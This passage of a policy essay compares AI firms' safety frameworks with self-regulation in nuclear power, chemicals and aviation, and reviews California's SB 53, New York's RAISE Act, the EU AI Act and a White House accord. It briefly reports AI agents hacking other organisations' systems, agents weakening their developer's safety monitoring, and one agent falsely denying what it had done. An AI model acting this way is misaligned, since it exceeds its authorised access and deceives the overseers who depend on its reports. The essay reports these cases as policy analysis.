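The influence could also run the other way, with good grades persuading staff that they work at a safe company. Some research on moral licensing suggests that managers relax when their firm beats its social target. If they do, coming first with a C+ might be bad for Anthropic.

To show that identity causes better scores, researchers would have to see a company's identity change while everything else stayed the same. Meta comes closest to this. It rose from sixth to fourth in the index, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. But Meta also published a fuller framework as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and the index can't separate the effects of the leadership change from those of the laws.

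### Compliance that nobody has checked

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that outsiders had done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Most of the frameworks were new, the companies published little, and there were no standardised external audits. They listed how well companies keep their voluntary commitments as an open question. They cited only one study of earlier promises, apparently the one by Wang and colleagues, which found uneven results. An earlier update from the same project, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had repeated that study's findings that companies did best on watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

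The same few people also did much of this work. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote its study of frameworks and led a chapter of the international report. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the international report, and Stuart Russell advised the report and graded companies for the index. They are well qualified, and the field is small, but agreement among their conclusions is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among people working independently.

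A few companies had promised outside checks. G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a safety report without checking whether the report was correct.

A better check could be fairly simple. To test the promise about insider threats, an auditor could arrange with a company's board for a trusted employee to try to copy part of a model, and see how long anyone took to notice.

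## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

AI companies rarely let outsiders check whether they keep their promises, but American nuclear power companies have had engineers from other companies inspect their plants for more than 40 years. People often cite this scheme as proof that self-regulation can work. The chemical industry tried a similar scheme without penalties and got worse results. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing's own employees do part of the certification work, and two planes of a model they helped certify crashed, killing 346 people.

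### Nuclear power: inspectors from the competition

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. In response, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, INPO has no legal authority over the plants. It sets goals above the legal minimum and lets each utility decide how to reach them.

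INPO visited each plant about every 17 months at the time of that review, and later about every two years. Its teams include experts on loan from other utilities, some 13,000 over the years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The team presents its findings in person to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant numerically, with 5 the worst. Between visits, INPO compares data from every plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

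INPO keeps its reports secret, but a bad grade still embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives had to attend a meeting on the evaluations, where the heads of weak plants had to answer for them. One chief executive, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of his coal-fired units in Ohio. If a plant still doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, pressure from INPO can also lead to changes of leadership or a shutdown.

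A bad grade also costs money. The utilities sponsor an insurer that covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost power. The insurer receives INPO's reports, and James Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts insurance rates among the reasons the system works. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's reactor. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

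A utility therefore has good reason to help a badly run plant it doesn't own. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon engineer who, with his managers' full support, spent a week advising operators at a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight. It licenses and inspects plants, and can fine or close them. Its inspectors at each plant have to read INPO's reports, but they can't keep copies or base regulatory action on them. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* mentions two occasions on which INPO took its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

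Even with all this, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

### How much the nuclear record proves

No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. Roughly 100 reactors have operated for most of that time, for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years. That is a good record, but it doesn't rule out a true rate of one such accident every 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years across the country. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

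It is also hard to say how much of the credit INPO deserves. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. In a book-length case study, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. A case study can show how the pressure worked, but not how many accidents it prevented.

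The GAO review also describes a failure relevant to the design of AI audits. In 1982 the NRC cut back its special inspections of how managers ran plants, because INPO was doing something similar and more thorough. One of the NRC's inspections took place at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984, but the plant's backup system for supplying cooling water later failed because of broken equipment and operator error. The NRC concluded that it should have looked at the equipment, and switched to inspections that followed a single safety system from design to testing.

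Secrecy can also leave the public uninformed. INPO argued that utilities would become defensive and less candid if it published their faults, which is probably true. But on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC didn't issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry in private. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

### Chemicals: promises without penalties

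Chemical companies had a similar reason to cooperate. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or doesn't trust.

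In 1989 the main American chemical trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste but could decide by how much, so using less office paper could in principle be enough. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

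In 2000 King and Lenox published a test of whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported under federal law between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this was dirtier than its peers, and if the gap shrank the next year, it had improved.

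Members polluted more than comparable firms and improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. However, few firms had joined or left during the period, so that comparison relied on few cases. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped, and were more cautious about whether it had done harm. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at the same pace, perhaps because activists and customers turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

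*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses problems with self-regulation schemes. Firms with the most to hide have a strong reason to join, members may do less than they promised if nobody can tell, and everyone shares the better reputation whether or not they helped earn it.

Later research, with data up to 2001, tried to correct for the kind of firm that joins. It estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants owned by non-members. But related research found that membership reduced accidents, by about three a year per 100 plants under one method and by fewer than one under another. These results are fairly consistent with each other, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. If AI companies are similar, their voluntary rules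 will do the most to prevent failures that hurt the company itself.

### Adding outside certification

The obvious remedy was outside verification. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry was answering its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification.

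*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Both studies could have missed a small effect.

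One likely reason is that the original codes never required a particular result. If the new system didn't either, a certifier could confirm that a company had a waste programme, with a manager in charge and the right paperwork, while the plant kept emitting as much as before. The outside review of procedures that Anthropic once promised had the same weakness. The many people who call for independent audits of AI companies should probably worry more about what the auditor measures.

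### Aviation: who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had full legal powers to regulate Boeing. But the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, and the administrator in charge of them was also a Boeing vice president.

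The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft, with larger engines that could make it unstable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way.

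The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it thought Boeing had captured. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main causes production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", which refers to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

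Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were broken, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. AI companies often defend a release the same way, by showing that it complied with a framework.

Boeing also relied on old evidence for a new product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company argued that MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. Google made a similar argument for its upgraded Deep Think, though the stakes were much lower. In both cases, the company itself decided that the new version was close enough to the old one.

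### What happened to Boeing's engineering pride

Boeing had a strong identity as a company of engineers, and its reputation probably made it easier for the FAA to trust it with so much of the checking. That identity didn't prevent the crashes. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient competitor, and Boeing wanted an aircraft that pilots of older 737s could fly without expensive simulator training. Lion Air alone ordered 201 of the new aircraft. Under this pressure, Boeing rejected a warning light for MCAS and removed references to the system from pilots' documents. According to the committee, the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

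Boeing is only one company, and Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. The airlines also made mistakes. For instance, the captain of the Lion Air jet's previous flight didn't record the switches his crew had used to save the aircraft. Many whistleblowers contacted the committee, which suggests that Boeing's staff hadn't stopped caring. But the people who cared most about engineering apparently didn't control the schedule, which is a warning to a company like Anthropic that expects its staff's values to protect it.

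Boeing also had a strong financial interest in building a safe aircraft. The crashes cost it billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). AI companies sometimes argue that they would never risk a disaster because it would ruin them, but Boeing could have made the same argument before the crashes.

### Shared fate

The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* gives Andrew King's later list of what successful schemes have in common. They use outside pressure to discipline members, evaluate them impartially, often bring in third parties to check, and have a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear case suggests adding a shared fate, meaning that each company suffers when another fails.

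| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2005 | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fate** | Strong, through reputation and insurance | Reputation only | Weak | Reputation and the threat of new rules |
| **Inspection by others** | Regular visits by rivals' experts | None required | FAA staff, who relied on Boeing's employees | Some, mostly by invitation |
| **Sanctions** | Grades, premiums, pressure to shut down | Expulsion, never used | FAA could refuse to certify | None that the industry imposes on itself |
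| **Regulator in reserve** | Strong and well informed | Enforced the law but not the industry's codes | Strong on paper, too trusting | Powerful but without a published standard |

One AI company's problems can affect the others to some extent. Two weeks after the US government shut off Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI had to launch GPT-5.6 to a short list of approved partners. But a company can also gain from a rival's failure. A business that loses access to Claude can switch to ChatGPT the same day, whereas customers of a nuclear plant that closed in the 1980s couldn't simply switch to another utility.

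A common insurance pool would give AI developers a financial reason to inspect one another. In a hypothetical pool, five developers split the cost of any accident equally, and one of them has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The accident would cost each of the others $2 billion, which averages $100 million a year. Without the pool, they would lose nothing directly and might gain the careless developer's customers. But no pool could pay for the catastrophes that worry people most, and insurers have no accident record from which to set a price.

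### Inspectors who understand the models

INPO's inspectors are good because they run reactors. In AI, the equivalent would be Google engineers inspecting OpenAI, where they would see the training methods that OpenAI most wants to hide from Google. Utilities had fewer secrets to keep from each other, partly because regulation limited competition between them. Government institutes and nonprofits such as METR don't compete with the companies, and they have already found things the companies missed. But they can look only at what a company shows them, while an INPO team goes into the plant.

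An industry-funded testing body like the one Demis Hassabis has proposed would be the closest AI equivalent to INPO. To match INPO, it would need access to models during training and internal use, because most of the 2026 incidents happened then.

### Penalties and the regulator behind them

An AI company that breaks a joint promise faces few consequences. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, for example, apparently faced no penalty from the other signatories. *Policing pollution*, a study published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, suggests that even a well-behaved majority may keep a voluntary code only if somebody forces the minority to keep it too. Trade associations can't easily do this because competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another, which leaves the job to a government or an independent body.

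*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides the best evidence on what a regulator adds. It examines which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, where self-regulation was most needed, were less likely to follow through.

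So a regulator seems to help more by monitoring every company than by extracting promises under threat. If the same holds for AI, the promises Anthropic made to the government while trying to get Fable 5 back on sale are less reliable than ones it made freely, and a company like xAI, which broke its own limit on dishonesty within a week, is a poor candidate to leave unmonitored. But the evidence comes from air pollution, where inspectors know what to look for.

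The June order showed that a government can shut down an AI model. The FAA likewise could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time, but it needed people who understood MCAS without depending on Boeing to explain it. Short and Toffel's finding is about surveillance, which requires staff and expertise as well as legal power.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has fewer leading companies than either nuclear power or chemicals. INPO had 27 members at one point, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and Responsible Care had about 160. A small group should find it easier to agree, and one large member may contribute more than its share because it has so much to lose. But each member's cooperation also matters more. If one of the 27 utilities had refused to cooperate, the other 26 could still have made their own plants safer, while a single AI developer that races ahead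 can put pressure on all the others to follow.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. INPO can visit a plant every two years because a reactor changes little between visits, but Anthropic had a successor to Fable 5 within three months. Periodic inspections of AI companies would often produce reports on models no longer in use. INPO's continuous monitoring is a better example for AI, where it might mean giving inspectors permanent access to the logs of a company's agents.

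The hardest difference is that there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI company. Kroll and colleagues argue that good test scores don't establish that a model is safe, because accidents come from the way software, people and organisations interact. MCAS, for example, responded as designed to the data it received. For this reason they are sceptical of much AI safety research. They also reject the idea of risk from AI as a disaster in itself, but a reader can accept their point about tests without sharing those views.

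A law required every large plant to report its emissions, including plants outside any scheme. Without those reports, King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care wasn't working. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. A similar law for AI could require every developer to report how many times its agents ran with internet access and how often they did something unauthorised. Someone would first have to define a run, because Anthropic and the British institute counted runs differently.

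## Laws and accords built on the companies' own rules

Since 2025, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to give companies' safety rules some legal force. This approach falls between self-regulation and ordinary safety law. Under self-regulation, a company can promise to limit jailbreaks and drop the promise a month later. A prescriptive law would set the limit, perhaps by banning the release of any model that helps with more than 1% of dangerous requests. The intermediate approach requires the company to publish a plan and punishes it for not following the plan, but lets the company decide whether to commit to 1%, 20% or "appropriate safeguards".

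In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi (2026) explains that companies design the precautions because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies get the power to check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws.

### What the laws require

California first tried a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to work out an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill that followed.

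Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it after the tech industry lobbied them. For example, CSIS compared versions of the bill and found that in July legislators added a requirement for developers to hire an outside evaluator, then later removed it. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

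SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A catastrophe here means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

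New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties to test models, reduce their risks, secure them and report incidents. A Code of Practice spells out how to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025, but the Act's duties apply to companies either way.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
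|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
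| **Who enforces it** | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

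For a big company, California's maximum fine is far smaller than the EU's. If a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue broke its own framework once, California could fine it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue. The EU could fine it up to $300 million for breaking the AI Act. A company that expects to earn millions of dollars a day from a new model won't delay the launch to avoid California's fine, but it might delay to avoid bad publicity.

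It is also hard to tell which companies the American laws cover, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used and outsiders can only estimate it. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53 would cover only those two companies. But Anthropic clearly thinks the law applies to it too, since it published a framework to comply.

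### What counts as an incident

The reporting deadlines apply only to what each law defines as an incident, so they are less strict than they look. In California, a loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

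OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so it probably fell outside this definition. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. If the breach had counted, the company would have had to report it by August 27 under California's 15-day rule, or by August 15 under New York's 72-hour rule. It told Services Australia on September 10. The California report would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the agency whose server was breached, so a law written for catastrophes is a poor way to make sure that victims of smaller failures hear about them.

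In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. These cases come closer to the definition, because one of the agents falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether that showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

Employees might report what their company doesn't, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a cover-up may have to rely on other laws. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from RAISE altogether.

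### How Anthropic chose what would bind it

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and AI systems that sabotage their developers or escape control. For each risk, Anthropic sorts models into tiers and describes how it would reduce the risk.

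This document is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still calls voluntary. Anthropic can therefore choose whether to put a promise in the document the state can enforce, in the voluntary policy, or in both. Its promise to pause was in the voluntary policy. SB 53 had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, and the law apparently made no difference.

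The law would have made only a small difference if the promise had been in the other document. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework as currently written, but Anthropic could have removed the promise by publishing a new version and giving its reasons within 30 days.

For example, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower hacking tier, California would probably have no case under SB 53 if the company removed the strict filters from Fable 5, even though those filters were the main reason Anthropic considered the model safe to release.

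Keeping two documents probably lets a company state more ambitious goals, because any lawyer would advise leaving them out of a text that can get it fined. OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law over one sentence in its Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether that dispute was the reason. But with two documents, readers have to check which one a promise is in to know whether the company can be fined for breaking it.

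SB 53 did strengthen at least one promise. xAI kept its 50% limit on dishonesty in the framework it wrote for the law, so the state could fine the company if it released another model that exceeded the limit, as its coding model did.

xAI could have avoided this risk by not stating a number, and its competitors have probably noticed. A company can also say little in a framework that looks respectable. The nonprofit METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU's code, with placeholders for a developer to fill in. The sample helps companies that take the task seriously, and common headings make frameworks easier to compare. But a company can also fill in all the right headings without anyone there having made a hard decision.

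### Enforcement so far

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public dispute began in much this way, when The Midas Project read OpenAI's system card, noticed a missing safeguard and told the press.

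Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). When he sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. No public case has yet tested whether California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

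He may have chosen the older laws because they let a court order a company to change what it does, or because SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly. Either way, the most serious legal action against a frontier developer so far didn't rely on SB 53, which was written for such companies.

Private plaintiffs may get a ruling on SB 53 first. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed under California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

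The EU has stronger powers, but it has had them for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

### An order and an accord without penalties

The US government came close to requiring reviews in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove risky models safe before releasing them to the public. But the order President Trump signed in June only lets companies volunteer to give the government early access to their models. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, so developers can't know what they would have to do to pass. Ten days after the signing, when officials wanted Fable 5 restricted, they used export controls instead.

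On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the name Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI the same day.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

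- Controls during training and use that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking systems it wasn't meant to touch.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

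Some companies would have to change a lot to do all this. SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor, and Anthropic's own policy requires a full external review only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety, while the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The accord also covers training, when many of the 2026 incidents happened and most company frameworks don't yet apply.

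But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories and the White House already disagreed about what they had achieved. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as more or less solved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sided with Amodei on this.

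The accord might still have legal consequences that its signatories didn't intend. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. A company that signs a public promise to hire an independent auditor but doesn't hire one could face a similar accusation. Trump doesn't seem to have had this in mind, since he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch bad actors, but not the FTC, which pursues companies for deceptive claims.

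On the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have required government review of frontier models. The industry-funded testing body that Demis Hassabis called for in July is still a proposal. The Dumfries House Principles, from December, are not law either.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would go considerably further, but it is still a bill. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer.

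The lowest tier covers anyone who has started training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the federal government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. A "very large" one, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to its unredacted records at any time.

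The bill would improve on SB 53 most by having a new Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. Unless the official set the minimum very low, a company could no longer comply by promising almost nothing.

The penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored part of its framework for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if California treated the lapse as one violation.

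The annual audit would check whether a company did what its framework says. The verification organisation would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit a large risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company expects its next model to save a million lives through medical research, and the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 50 million people. The expected death toll is 500,000, so the expected benefits outweigh the risk. Most people would not want a private company to take that bet, and the estimate of a million lives saved would probably come from the company itself.

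The Act would also create a proper procedure for emergencies, letting the commerce secretary restrict a model by finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to explain the basis for the order and state what the developer must do to get it lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. The federal government could restrict a frontier model on these grounds only through this procedure. If the Act had been law in June, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to prove to get Fable 5 back on sale.

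In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers in these areas, and the bill names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the functions that Congress takes over. The bill's clause follows the second condition quite closely. Whether the bill meets the first depends heavily on minimum requirements that nobody has written yet, so states would give up existing laws before they could read the federal rules.

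### The case for letting companies write the rules

Companies know the most about their models. Trump made a crude version of this argument when he said it was very hard for anyone from outside to get into such complex systems. Outsiders can still find problems by testing a model, as the British AI Security Institute did when it found dangerous behaviour in Mythos 5 that Anthropic's first search had missed. But a regulator that wanted to prescribe how to train a model would need knowledge that hardly anyone outside the companies has.

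Companies can also change their rules faster than legislatures can change laws. About 15 months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in about five months. Some of those changes weakened the policy, so speed isn't always good for the public. But a legislature may take years to correct a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act shows how easily a legislature can focus on a recent problem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and people worried about distillation. New York's legislators then added distilled models to a draft of the act. They later removed the passage, probably because it wouldn't have covered small but powerful models made with other techniques, as CSIS explains.

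The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations may have the same problem. If developers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the American laws won't cover those models. The EU can designate a smaller model as risky, but the FRONTIER Act would let the government only raise its thresholds, not lower them.

Another worry is that regulation protects the biggest companies, which can afford the lawyers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. An established company can easily support such a law, because it costs the company little and might slow down a newcomer. This worry is fair in general but weak for SB 53, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. It would be a stronger objection to a licensing system, or to the FRONTIER Act's yearly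 audits, which could apply to a start-up that had raised a lot of money but sold very little.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, proposed in 2025 that government license private bodies to certify AI developers, which would provide outside oversight without having regulators write the rules. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from some lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Several such bodies could try different standards, and the government could withdraw a licence from one that did a bad job. However, developers might choose the most lenient certifier and still get the legal protection. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the outcome of the debate, though it doesn't make his earlier argument wrong.

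The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is friendlier to pure self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the White House accord as a step towards a common standard that the industry itself would run, although he thinks it leaves important questions open.

### The case for rules from outside

The main objection to laws and accords built on the companies' own rules is that executives can ignore internal warnings. On the day the companies promised in the accord to police themselves, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before its models began hacking other people's systems. OpenAI's internal monitoring had worked to the extent that staff noticed the problem and reported it. Executives could also ignore an internal team of the kind the accord calls for, because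 the team would work for them.

Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code, argues that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluations, but a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception resembles Boeing's argument that MCAS had already worked on a tanker.

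Competition is another reason for external rules. As the example of two labs showed, a penalty for carelessness has to apply to both. A company that signs the accord and spends a month on an audit can't be sure the other five will do the same. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer have signed no such accord.

A law can also apply to developers that promise nothing. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework, and the other signatories could do little about it. The EU can fine a company whether or not it signed the code. The American state laws are weaker here, because a careless developer with a dangerous model would be exempt from their main duties if its revenue were $400 million.

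Some critics want courts to play a larger role. Alex Pascal, who runs a technology research centre at Harvard, told NPR that the risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the developers' race, the costs of which fall on the public. Liability doesn't require officials to know the right safeguards in advance, because the developer pays for the harm and has to work out how to avoid it. This suits incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the damage is limited and somebody can sue, but it works poorly for the worst cases, because a company that caused a trillion dollars in damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

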